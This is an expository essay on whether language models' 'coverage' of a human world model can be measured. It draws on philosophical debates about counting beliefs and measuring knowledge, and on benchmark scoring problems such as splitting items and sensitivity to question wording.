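# The missing inventory problem: can we measure how much of a human world model a language model has?

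## What a coverage score claims, and why it needs a total

A world model is whatever in a mind or machine lets it tell what is true, what could happen and what would follow from what. The idea predates artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts that the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. The magazine's example is a person who knows, without trying it, not to step in front of a moving train.

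Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Once they began to answer questions about trains, kitchens and other people's motives, researchers started to argue about whether they have world models too. Some people also ask how much of a human world model they have. In this report, coverage means the share of a human world model that a language model also has, such as half or 80%, possibly with some contents counting more than others.

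Researchers also use "world model" more narrowly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for models of the physical world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say a network contains a world model when a simple function can read some simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. They include the example of a single artificial neuron, in a network trained on Amazon reviews, whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. A network can therefore meet their definition by modeling one small thing, so meeting it doesn't show what share of a human world model the network has. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, notes that the term has no single agreed definition and describes human world models as compressed models of how parts of the world work, which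 a person can run forward to make predictions. Asking what share of a human's understanding a machine has acquired requires a definition at least that broad, because human understanding covers promises and birthdays as well as falling objects.

### What a human world model contains

People who describe a human world model usually mention beliefs, concepts and causal expectations.

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox, which most people would accept at once but few have ever thought.

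Beliefs are made from concepts, such as *mug*, *desk* and *bigger*. Having a concept takes more than knowing its definition. A cook who has the concept *lid* can pick out the pot that is missing one, and will cover it with a plate if they can't find a lid.

Causal expectations are expectations about what leads to what, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several grades of them in people. Someone watching milk on a hot stove predicts that it will boil over. The same person expects that turning down the heat would stop it, which is a judgement about an action. Afterwards, while wiping the stove, they can also judge that the milk would have stayed in the pan if the heat had been lower. People have causal expectations about each other as well as about physical things. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) includes in human world models the people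 around us and our rough versions of their world models. I expect my sister to be annoyed about the stove because I have some idea of what she will think happened.

The three kinds overlap. "Glass breaks when dropped" is a belief, part of having the concept *glass*, and a causal expectation. A list with separate entries for beliefs, concepts and expectations might include it three times.

An inventory would be a complete list of the items that make up a human world model, if one existed. An item is one unit on a list, whether a belief, a concept, a fact or a test question.

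### Coverage as a fraction

Suppose an inventory exists and call it H. For each item i in H, let m_i be 1 if the language model has the item and 0 if it does not, and let w_i be the weight of the item, meaning how much it counts. Then

coverage = (sum of w_i × m_i) ÷ (sum of w_i), with both sums running over every item in H.

The numerator is the total weight of the items that the model shares with the human, and the denominator is the total weight of everything the human has. With equal weights, the score is the number of shared items divided by the number of items the human has. Items that only the model has, such as the boiling points of a few thousand solvents, are not in H and so do not affect the score. A model could therefore reach 100% and still differ enormously from the person.

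Computing the fraction requires five choices that the resulting percentage doesn't show: which items go on the list, when two items count as one, whose mind the list describes, how much weight each item gets, and what test shows that a model has an item.

Roughly similar scores exist. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how far AI systems had come towards artificial general intelligence, which they define as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Most of that score concerns abilities such as memory and speed, so it is not a coverage score for a world model. One component comes close: common sense, which they describe as a "vast set of shared, obvious background knowledge about how the world works". A model earns full marks for it by getting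 more than 85% on one set of questions about everyday physical tasks and more than 80% on another about everyday morality, with no partial credit. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks.

Hendrycks and his colleagues call their knowledge tests selective, and they usually treat a good score on a particular collection of questions as necessary but not sufficient to establish an ability. They do not take full marks to mean that GPT-4 already had the whole of the vast set, which is what full marks would mean if the score measured coverage. But a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether it is meant as a measure of coverage or as a necessary condition for an ability.

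Choosing the items is hard because nobody has settled what they are. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), a test of basic physical and social knowledge, gives as one reason for the difficulty that "the building blocks of world models are ill-defined". Choosing whose mind to use is no easier. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample tasks for popular culture is to supply the next word of the song "White Christmas", and they mark their popular culture examples as centred on the United States. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might fail the task without any gap in their understanding of the world.

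The same framework weights its ten broad abilities equally, at ten points each, so speed, which includes reaction time and the handling of a mouse pointer, counts as much as general knowledge. Its designers say that other weightings could be reasonable. The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combined GPT-5's ten scores and got 58% with a plain average and 24% with a formula that penalises unevenness.

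Whether a model counts as having an item depends on the test. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. A scorer would credit GPT-4 with the item under the first wording but not the second, and would miss the discrepancy by using only one. Newer models may well pass both versions, but the scoring problem remains. Smaller changes of wording can matter too. Ivanova and colleagues found that swapping the names and objects in their questions moved some models' accuracy by as much as seven percentage points.

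The ball and the sphere also raise the question of when two items count as one. A rule for deciding this is called a rule of individuation, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right for beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ani thinks that salmon and whales are both fish, while Sanjay thinks this of salmon but not of whales. Atomists say that the two share the belief that salmon are fish. Holists say that they don't quite share it, because a belief's content depends on the beliefs around it, and Ani's idea of a fish differs from Sanjay's. Under a strict holist rule, hardly any two people have an item in common, and a language model would score close to zero against Ani for the same reason that Sanjay would. Other rules merge too much. On one view, beliefs that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances have the same content. Mathematical truths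 hold in all circumstances, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" would count as a single item, and a child who knew only the first would get credit for the second.

### Ten items about kitchens

A small example shows how much the choice of what counts as one item can affect a score by itself. Suppose a list has ten equally weighted items about kitchens. A model passes six of them, including "glass breaks when dropped", and fails four, so it scores 60%.

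Now someone replaces "glass breaks when dropped" with eleven variants, such as "a wine glass breaks when dropped" and "a jam jar breaks when dropped." The list now has twenty items, nine old and eleven new. The model passes all eleven new items and five of the old ones, sixteen in total, so its score is 80%, even though the model hasn't changed.

| The list | Passed | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
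| Ten kitchen items | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| The glass item split into 11 variants, all passed | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| The glass item split into 91 variants, all passed | 96 | 100 | 96% |
| One failed item split into 11 variants, all failed | 6 | 20 | 30% |

If the glass item is split into k variants, the score is (5 + k) ÷ (9 + k), which approaches 100% as k grows. If a failed item is split into k variants instead, the score is 6 ÷ (9 + k), which approaches zero.

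Giving each of the eleven variants a weight of one eleventh makes them count together as one item and returns the score to 60%. But this assumes that the variants are really one item, which is the point in dispute and isn't always clear. Most people expect a wine glass to shatter on tiles and would be less sure about a thick tumbler on a carpet. Someone who knows only that glass breaks knows less than they do, so a list that separates some of these cases records a real difference. We would still have to decide how many cases to separate, and that choice changes the score.

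### The argument by premises

The doubt about coverage scores can be put as a short argument:

1. Coverage is a share of something.
2. A share needs a total, or else a sample with known chances of selection.
3. For a human world model there is neither.
4. So the share is undefined.

The first premise is compatible with ordinary test results. A report that a model answered 80% of a set of questions has a total, which is the number of questions in the set. The argument applies once someone uses that 80% to make a claim about what people know.

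The second premise allows for a sample because a share can usually be estimated without a full count. A librarian who wants to know what part of a million books is in French can draw 500 entries from the catalogue at random. If 60 are French, the share is about 12%, give or take three points. The estimate is sound because every book had the same known chance of selection. If the librarian takes 500 books off the returns trolley instead, the result describes what people borrow. Statisticians call the catalogue a sampling frame, which is the list or rule used to draw a sample, and a book missing from it can never be selected.

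Some world models come with a total. In the board game Othello, the board has 64 squares, each of them black, white or empty. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on sequences of Othello moves and then recovered the whole board from its internal activity. If they had recovered only 56 squares, they could reasonably have said that the model had seven eighths of the board. Yildirim and Paul point out that this depends on being able to list the building blocks, and they suspect that nobody can do so for many of the world models that people use and talk about.

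The third premise is the one to examine, and people who accept it may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that nobody has made the list. The human world model would then be like a library without a catalogue, where the share of French books has an exact value that nobody knows. If the premise means only this, the conclusion goes too far, because coverage would be defined but unknown, and finding it would take a great deal of work.

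A stronger claim is that nobody could make the list. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. If each of those beliefs is an item and all items count equally, the denominator of the score is infinite. The claim leaves open whether something other than a list, perhaps a rule that generates the items, could supply the total or the sample.

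The strongest claim is that there is no fact for a list to record. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson tied belief to interpretation. On Dennett's account, a woman who boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies believes that a hurricane may be coming because attributing that belief to her, along with some others, makes sense of the pattern in her behavior. He and Davidson both held that in at least some cases two incompatible sets of attributions fit a person equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, there may be no fact of the matter in such a case about whether the person really holds a particular belief. If so, there would be no right answer about whether to include that belief in an inventory, however much time and money its compilers had, and the share would be undefined.

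The sections that follow test these readings, beginning with the attempt to count what one person believes.

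## Can a person's beliefs be counted?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and fewer than a million. Schwitzgebel points out that she would presumably agree to each of these claims if someone asked, would be surprised to learn that it was false, and relies on it implicitly in what she does. If that is enough for believing something, she has infinitely many beliefs about the beer, as with the number of planets.

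If the inventory were infinite, the coverage fraction would depend on the order in which the beliefs were listed. Suppose Cynthia has infinitely many beliefs about her eggs, as she does about her beer, and a language model shares all of her beer beliefs and none of her egg beliefs. If the list alternates between the two kinds, the model shares half of any long stretch of it. If the list has nine beer beliefs for every egg belief, the model shares 90%. Yet both lists contain every belief of both kinds. Weights that shrink quickly enough would give the list a finite total, but the score would then depend on which beliefs got the large weights.

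### Stored beliefs and derived beliefs

Hartry Field and William Lycan were among the philosophers who noticed the problem in the 1970s and 1980s. The usual reply is that Cynthia does not store all these beliefs. Perhaps she has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. Because she also knows that Lucky Lager is a beer, she can quickly work out that the door holds four bottles of beer. She can just as quickly work out that it holds fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager, fewer than six, and so on. Philosophers call a stored belief a core belief, and one that a person holds without having stored it separately a tacit belief. On this account, an inventory could list only the core beliefs and would be finite.

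The count would also depend on how each person stored their beliefs. Cynthia's flatmate might have stored two beliefs, that there are four beers in the door and that the beers in the door are Lucky Lagers. They would both answer any question about the beer in the door the same way, but Cynthia's inventory would have one item where the flatmate's had two.

Schwitzgebel thinks the distinction between core and tacit beliefs creates more problems than it solves. Cynthia's beliefs about the beer can differ in location, price, brand, number and so on. Nine such variables with ten possible values each give 10⁹ combinations, so she plausibly has about a billion closely related beliefs. Even 1% of them would be ten million beliefs to store about one small matter. Nearly all of her beliefs must therefore be tacit, so a list of core beliefs would omit them.

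Adding tacit beliefs back to the count would require a rule for which ones a person has. Counting whatever she can quickly derive would include too much. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 4. But most people who know the rule don't seem to believe this until they have done the sum. Before then, they are only disposed to believe it, which Schwitzgebel distinguishes from believing it. Requiring a faster derivation might exclude this case, but speed is a matter of degree, so it doesn't set a sharp boundary on what a person tacitly believes.

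He adds that in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with two conflicting stored beliefs would arguably believe everything. This objection is easier to answer. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that people store their beliefs in separate fragments that need not agree. One of their examples is the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Lewis did not infer arbitrary claims from this contradiction. If people derive tacit beliefs only from what is in the same fragment, a contradiction between fragments does not make them believe everything.

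A count based on derivability can also miss some beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess computer whose many programmed strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game. Nobody programmed in "get the queen out early", and the computer cannot quickly derive it from what was programmed in. According to the entry, people could have beliefs of this kind, which show up as a pattern in what they do. A list of stored beliefs and everything that follows quickly from them would omit such beliefs.

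Schwitzgebel also doubts that any realistic test could separate core beliefs from tacit ones. Cynthia may have stored "there's beer in the fridge" and left the claim about Lucky Lager tacit, or done the reverse, or stored both. Timing her answers might be a start, but the times would also reflect how long she took to process the words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more hopeful because, other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than remembering it. So a person who has stored only that there are eight planets should confirm "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that other things are not always equal. Recalling the password for a website you haven't visited in a while may take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, a question you have probably never considered.

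Timing might settle the matter for a well-matched pair of sentences, but nobody could use it for a whole inventory. At one question a second, Cynthia would need about 32 years without sleep to answer for her billion beliefs about beer. Asking the questions could also add to the beliefs being counted. Daniel Dennett once told an audience that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and guessed that none of his listeners had thought of this before. After hearing it, some of them may have stored it.

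Cynthia would agree to infinitely many statements, so no finite list could include them all. An inventory of the beliefs she has stored may still be possible, provided that she stores separate beliefs at all.

### When two beliefs are one

Counting beliefs also requires a rule for telling one belief from another. The philosopher Michael Williams believed that his dog was in the garden, and wondered whether he also believed that it was not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia, or whether the original belief somehow included these. He wrote that asking how many beliefs he had was like asking how many drops of water there are in a bucket. In *The Measure of Knowledge*, Nick Treanor (2013) cites this alongside W. V. Quine's complaint that philosophers have no standard for saying when two propositions are the same.

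Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret another person's words without taking most of that person's beliefs to be true. "Most" sounds like a comparison of numbers, but he conceded that there is "no useful way to count beliefs", and so no clear meaning in saying that most of them are true. He suggested instead that we presume that a belief is true if it fits with a significant mass of the person's other beliefs.

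One obvious reply is that people often pick out single beliefs. Believing that here is one hand and believing that here is another look like two beliefs, and Williams himself says that he has many. There may also be a correct rule for counting beliefs that philosophers haven't found, in which case everyone has a definite number of beliefs that nobody knows. Treanor reads Williams as denying that any such number exists, and points out that if beliefs are countable, you have either an odd or an even number of them right now. Many philosophers find that deeply wrong but can't say why. Treanor grants that their discomfort is a reason to ask whether beliefs are countable but doesn't settle the question.

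Someone could also count beliefs by adopting a rule. Census officials, for example, count people who share a kitchen as one household, and anyone can then check the number of households in a street. An arbitrary rule would work for beliefs too if nothing important depended on the choice, but a different rule would give a different coverage score, as the ten kitchen items showed.

### Letters, seas and red things

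The German logician Gottlob Frege concluded that a concept can have a finite number only if it isolates the things that fall under it and does not let us divide them up however we like. The concept *letter* meets this condition. It separates the *t* in "three" from the *h* and the *h* from the *r*, so we can count five letters. The concept *red* does not meet it, because if we cut a red cloth in half, both halves are red, and so are their halves. Peter Geach's example was the seven seas. Despite the phrase, he wrote, nobody could set out to discover how many seas there are, because the word "sea" does not divide up the world's water in the way that "letter" divides up print.

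Treanor argues that a person's beliefs are hard to count in the way that red things or seas are, and letters are not. He borrows a sentence of Frege's: "Because ice is less dense than water, it floats on water." Someone who believes this also believes that ice is less dense than water, that anything less dense than water floats on it, and that ice floats on water. These four thoughts are all different, but if they were all that a person believed, it would be odd to say that they believed exactly four things, since two of the thoughts together already contain the thought that ice floats on water. We can divide the belief into parts in several ways, and Treanor sees no privileged way that captures everything in it without overlap.

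Another reason Treanor gives for doubting that beliefs can be counted is that they depend on each other. Nobody could believe that there is milk in the refrigerator and believe nothing else. To believe it, a person needs some grasp of milk, of refrigerators and of how one thing can contain another, which means believing a good deal more. Dependence alone does not prevent counting, since the police can count the members of a gang even though nobody can be a gang's only member. But Treanor claims that believing there is milk in the refrigerator involves the other beliefs in a way that being one member of a gang does not involve the other members. He suggests treating "belief" as a word like "water", for a stuff that a person can have more or less of, with each sentence marking out a portion of it. Philosophers would then need a way to measure it other than counting sentences.

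Frege's condition would be much easier to meet if people stored their beliefs as something like written sentences. Each sentence would have a beginning and an end, and two copies of it would be recognisable as such. How easily beliefs can be counted therefore depends largely on how the mind stores them.

### Beliefs as a map

In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), David Lewis asked what would follow if beliefs took the form of a map. A piece of paper might record that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, a neighbouring district of Melbourne. If the paper is covered in writing, perhaps you can tear out the one sentence that says this and nothing more. If it is a map, any scrap that shows this will also show that the two districts are adjacent, that a street runs along the border, and something about their size and shape, so no scrap contains exactly one belief. Lewis wrote that if beliefs are like that,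 "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have them "the way you have the blues, or the mumps, or the shivers".

Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of the mind leaves open whether beliefs are map-like. He held that a person really has a whole system of beliefs and desires, and that this system is the basic thing with content, whether or not it divides into parts.

Maps have some advantages as a model of belief. Moving a mountain north on a map immediately changes both its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis, whereas someone with a written list would have to work out each change and rewrite the entries. People seem to adjust many beliefs at a time without effort, which favours the map. But no single map can show Lewis's own beliefs about Nassau Street, which he took to run north–south and parallel to an east–west railroad. Vague beliefs are also hard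 to map. Someone can write that there are some lakes east of the mountain without specifying how many or where, but can't easily draw that on a map.

Robert Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, objected that Lewis had confused what a person believes with the thing in the head that carries it. He argued that the word "beliefs" refers to the propositions a person believes. Even if Cynthia has a single map-like structure in her head, that structure gives her many beliefs, just as one street map shows both that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy and where the rivers are. It is therefore correct to speak of her beliefs in the plural, however hard it is to divide the map into parts.

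Treanor accepts that the question is about content but thinks Lewis's difficulty arises there too. He asks what content would amount to exactly one proposition. Even for a claim as simple as "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" to be true, much else has to be true, including things about places and directions, and nothing marks where that one truth stops and the next begins.

One of Stalnaker's own remarks supports the same conclusion. If a proposition is any set of possible ways the world could be, and two people's total views of the world differ at all, then infinitely many propositions follow from both views and infinitely many follow from one but not the other. Stalnaker avoids some of this trouble by considering only propositions that the people's own theories can express, but Cynthia can express "fewer than n bottles" for any number n. Stalnaker has the better argument about the word "beliefs",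 but he shows only that a person can believe many things, not that there is a specific number of things the person believes.

### A hidden list or no list

Whether an inventory could exist therefore depends partly on what believing is. Representationalists hold that, in the central cases, believing something means having a mental representation with that content that plays the right role in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, thought these representations were sentences in an innate language of thought. One of his reasons was that people who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can also think that cats are dull and dogs are splendid, as though they were rearranging the same words.

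Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add experimental evidence from the 1950s, when the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues found that people told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions describe the same cards, but the difference makes sense if people store them as differently built sentences and have to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting on the second. This is good evidence that people represent some of their beliefs, though not necessarily all, in a sentence-like form.

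If representationalists of this kind are right, each person's head contains a finite list of beliefs, and we can't take an inventory only because nobody can read the list. Coverage would then be defined but unknown. But the list might include both halves of a contradiction, kept in different fragments, and it would be unclear whether to count a belief stored in two fragments once or twice. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves accept that a scientific theory of stored beliefs will often disagree with ordinary judgements about what people believe. A model's share of such a list might have little to do with its share of what we would ordinarily say Cynthia knows about her kitchen.

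Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think as someone who believed it would. On this view, Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge if she is disposed to go there when she wants one, say yes when asked if there is any, and be surprised to find none. These dispositions may or may not come from a sentence stored in her mind. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Something inside extraverts explains why they accept party invitations, but it doesn't have to be a switch set to "E".

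On this view, belief comes in degrees. A person who slowly forgets someone's name over many years spends a long time partly believing that the name is right. An inventory could allow for this by giving each item a number between 0 and 1, for both the person and the model. Deciding which items to include is a deeper difficulty. We can pick any sentence and ask how well Cynthia's dispositions fit it, but her dispositions do not determine a single complete list of sentences.

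The dispute between representationalism and dispositionalism is unresolved. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism fails, and they defend representationalism by pointing out that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. That variety would make beliefs harder to count, since a mind that used both sentences and maps would have countable units for only part of what it believed. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, reject both theories. They propose that when we say what someone believes, we are giving a useful model of that person's unconscious dispositions rather than reporting a lasting mental state. If they are right, the number of beliefs in a description of Cynthia depends on how detailed a model someone wants.

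Researchers have begun to test whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, such as a probability, a decision or a bet. They used some of the outputs to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and tried to predict the others from it. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weak ones. For the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

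That gives a scorer some reason to trust a capable model's answer about a particular item. But Smolin and Wilder chose every question themselves, and their method measures how strongly a model believes something a researcher has thought to ask about. It doesn't show how many beliefs the model has or which questions a complete list would contain.

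## What it is to know more than someone else

Hardly anyone doubts that an adult knows more than a ten-year-old, whether or not beliefs can be counted. So the adult may have more of some quantity, and measuring it might give the total that a list of beliefs could not.

Treanor asks only what makes it true that one person knows more than another. He compares knowledge with hardness. One stone is harder than another if it can scratch the other and the other can't scratch it, and this can be true even if neither stone has any particular amount of hardness. A coverage score such as "60%" requires more than a ranking, because it describes an amount.

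### Counting truths

Treanor argues against the obvious view that an adult knows more than a toddler because the adult knows a larger number of truths. Suppose there are infinitely many truths and each of us knows finitely many. Taking a finite number away from an infinite one leaves the same infinite number, so a professor and a toddler are ignorant of equally many truths. But the professor is plainly less ignorant, so being less ignorant can't mean missing fewer truths. In *Atoms and Knowledge*, Treanor makes a similar argument about a pie cut into quarters. One slice contains exactly as many points as the other three together, yet three slices are more pie.

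The one exception is that if the adult knew everything the child knows and something else besides, we could say the adult knows more even if both knew infinitely many things. Treanor thinks such cases are too rare to help, since adults forget things, as he has forgotten some of what he knew at ten.

Treanor argues that counting truths can't rank people by how much they know, even if each person knows only finitely many. In his example, Smith travels the world and comes to know everything in the thirty-volume *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which we are to suppose is entirely true. Jones has spent his life in a small windowless room with a crude tape measure, which he repeatedly pulls out and reads, remembering each result. He learns, for example, that the tape read somewhere between 55 and 56 inches on the 18,756,391st pull. An encyclopedia sentence might contain several basic truths, so Treanor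 stipulates that Jones works fast enough to learn one of his truths for every basic truth that Smith learns. Counting therefore can't put Smith ahead, but Treanor thinks it is obvious that Smith knows far more.

A defender of counting could say that the two men know equally much and that Smith's knowledge is just worth more. Treanor replies that gold miners prefer veins to dust because veins contain more gold, and nobody concludes that miners want something other than gold. *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error* (Treanor, 2019) has a second example that supports him. Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, that it grew up around a castle, and so on. Zachary knows just as many truths about Edinburgh, but his are like "Socrates never visited Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh is not the number 5". For all he knows, Edinburgh could be the Andromeda Galaxy. It is hard to see this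 as only a difference in value, because Zachary has no idea what Edinburgh is. The dispute hardly matters for a coverage score, since the items shouldn't all count the same on either view.

We can't measure knowledge by counting sentences either. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, compares this to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting the swigs. "John is a bachelor" tells us more than "John is male", though each is one sentence. Giving one mark per test question makes the same mistake. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor doubts that sentences can be broken down into basic truths of equal size, as some philosophers hoped. A tourist pamphlet may state that a castle is made of sandstone without explaining everything that sandstone is, so rewriting the sentence in basic truths would add information that the pamphlet didn't contain.

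### Distance from the actual world

Treanor's next candidate uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. If I don't know whether it is raining in Lima, I can't rule out worlds where it is or worlds where it isn't. Among the worlds a person can't rule out, one is furthest from the actual world. On this account, the closer that world is, the more the person knows.

This explains why some truths count for more than others. A world without electrons is very different from ours, while a world where Treanor's shirt has an odd rather than even number of threads is almost the same. Learning that there are electrons therefore brings the furthest world not yet ruled out much closer to ours, while learning about the threads barely changes its distance. This account would also count Smith as knowing more than Jones, whose readings leave open worlds without stars.

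But the measure fails for necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, which hold in every possible world. Learning one rules out no worlds, so by this measure a student could finish a mathematics degree knowing no more than before. The measure also doesn't count learning what follows from something already known. Someone who knew all the facts about particles, but no chemistry or biology, would arguably gain nothing by learning both, since the facts about particles already determine the rest. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between worlds. Existing proposals depend on how similar two worlds are overall, which requires deciding how much each kind of similarity counts.

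### How like the world a picture is

Treanor therefore suggests using similarity directly. A person knows more if their knowledge gives them a picture that is more like the world. The picture can be incomplete, just as a painting of Genghis Khan can be a good or bad likeness while leaving open the year of his birth and whether he ever tasted spearmint. Learning a theorem adds something to the picture even though it rules out no possible world, so this proposal avoids the first two failures of distance.

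Treanor gives the example of two machines that each copy an apple. Scientists would struggle to tell the first copy from the original. The second is slightly too tall, with pebbly skin and flesh as light as foam. The first is clearly better, but we can't explain why by counting the properties each copy shares with the apple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. An apple and Mount Everest share infinitely many, if we count properties such as being smaller than a billion light years across. Some properties must matter more to similarity than others, and we need to know which.

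Treanor admits that he has moved the problem rather than solved it, and calls his proposal "as much a retreat as an advance". He argues that philosophers need an account of similarity anyway, so they now have one problem instead of two. Goodman thought that the importance of a property changes with context and interest. If so, how much a person knows would change with them too. Treanor hopes that some properties are objectively more important, since electrons seem to form a more natural class than things that are either negatively charged or citrus fruit. Even if he is right, that would give us a ranking without units, and nobody can yet say what it would mean for a picture to be 60% like the world.

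Measuring what people can do runs into the same difficulty. Smith could do more than someone who had read only the pamphlet, but to say how much more, we would need to know where one ability stops and the next begins.

### Counting answers to a question

Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing more (about questions)*, returns to counting, but counts the possible complete answers to a particular question, meaning those that settle the whole question. Suppose only Rosa and Tom might have come to a party. "Who came?" then has four complete answers: neither of them, only Rosa, only Tom, or both. A person knows more about the question if they can rule out more of these answers.

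| What someone knows | Answers ruled out | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| If Rosa came, Tom did too | Only Rosa | 1 |
| Rosa came | Neither; only Tom | 2 |
| Rosa and Tom both came | Neither; only Rosa; only Tom | 3 |

The middle two rows are partial answers, and ranking them by the count makes sense. Someone who knows that Rosa came is closer to the full answer than someone who knows only that Tom came if she did.

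This avoids two of the problems with counting beliefs. The question determines the units, and the endless consequences of a belief don't add to what is measured. If the question is how many bottles of beer are in Cynthia's fridge, and she knows there are four, she can rule out every other number. Her beliefs that there are fewer than 100 and fewer than 101 rule out nothing more.

It also suggests a question-relative form of coverage: the number of wrong answers someone has ruled out, divided by the total number of wrong answers. Knowing that Rosa came would score two thirds. Habgood-Coote himself considers using proportions to compare knowledge of different questions. Someone who rules out 3 of the 4 answers to one question has settled it, but by a plain count she would know more about a question with 64 answers if she had ruled out 16 of them.

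The proportion of wrong answers ruled out can be a misleading measure of knowledge, though, when the question gets bigger. With ten possible guests there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete answers, and finding out about any one guest halves the number remaining. Someone who knows about three guests has 128 answers left, so they have ruled out 896 of the 1,023 wrong ones and score 88%, despite knowing nothing about the other seven. Habgood-Coote says it isn't obvious that each answer ruled out adds the same amount of knowledge, and this example gives a good reason to doubt that it does.

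We could count halvings instead, which would give three out of ten, or 30%. But that is the same as giving each guest one mark, so we are again using a list of equally weighted items. If we also ask who sent a present, the same person's score falls to 15%.

Treating all complete answers as equal causes another problem. To adapt one of Habgood-Coote's examples, suppose one person has narrowed the number of planets down to 7, 8 or 9, and another to 8, 100 or 972. Each has three answers left, but the first seems to know more. Habgood-Coote suggests that the first person knows more about some further question, such as whether there are fewer than 100 planets. Another explanation, which again relies on distance, is that 7 and 9 are closer to the truth than 100 and 972.

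Some questions also have infinitely many answers. If the question is which points in space and time contain an electron, knowing whether a single point contains one rules out infinitely many answers. Here Habgood-Coote falls back on counting the points a person knows about, and accepts that this is a makeshift solution.

### Matching a person instead of the world

These measures all concern how much of the truth someone knows, but a human world model also includes mistakes. If Ani thinks whales are fish, that mistake is part of her world model. A language model that classes whales as mammals knows more about whales than she does, but it would match her world model better if it made the same mistake.

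If we score a model against the world, we have to decide how heavily to penalize errors. Treanor's *The Proper Work of the Intellect* retells Wayne Riggs's story of two inspectors at widget factories. One passed a single widget, which worked. The other passed 90,000 that worked and 10,000 that didn't. Which inspector did better depends on how much a defective widget harms the company. Coverage avoids this choice by ignoring the model's extra beliefs, but that is a serious flaw. A model that agreed with every sentence put to it, including contradictory ones, would agree with all of Ani's beliefs and score 100%.

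Counting shared beliefs fails much as counting truths did. Treanor quotes David Vander Laan's argument about possible worlds, which also applies to minds if we assume that those minds draw obvious conclusions. Suppose Ani accepts that whales are fish and a model rejects it, but both accept that Paris is in France. Ani will then accept "if Paris is in France, whales are fish", and the model will reject it. We can do the same with every other shared belief, so a single disagreement produces at least as many disagreements as there are shared beliefs.

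We can still make some comparisons without counting beliefs. If a model shares all of Ani's beliefs, its coverage of her is complete. If one model shares all the beliefs that another shares with her, plus at least one more, it covers more. But if each model shares a belief with her that the other lacks, we can't rank them this way.

Distance from the actual world is a worse measure. Ani has no view about most things, so many possible worlds fit what she believes, and each may be a different distance away. If she also holds contradictory beliefs, as David Lewis did about Nassau Street, no possible world fits them all, so there is no distance to measure.

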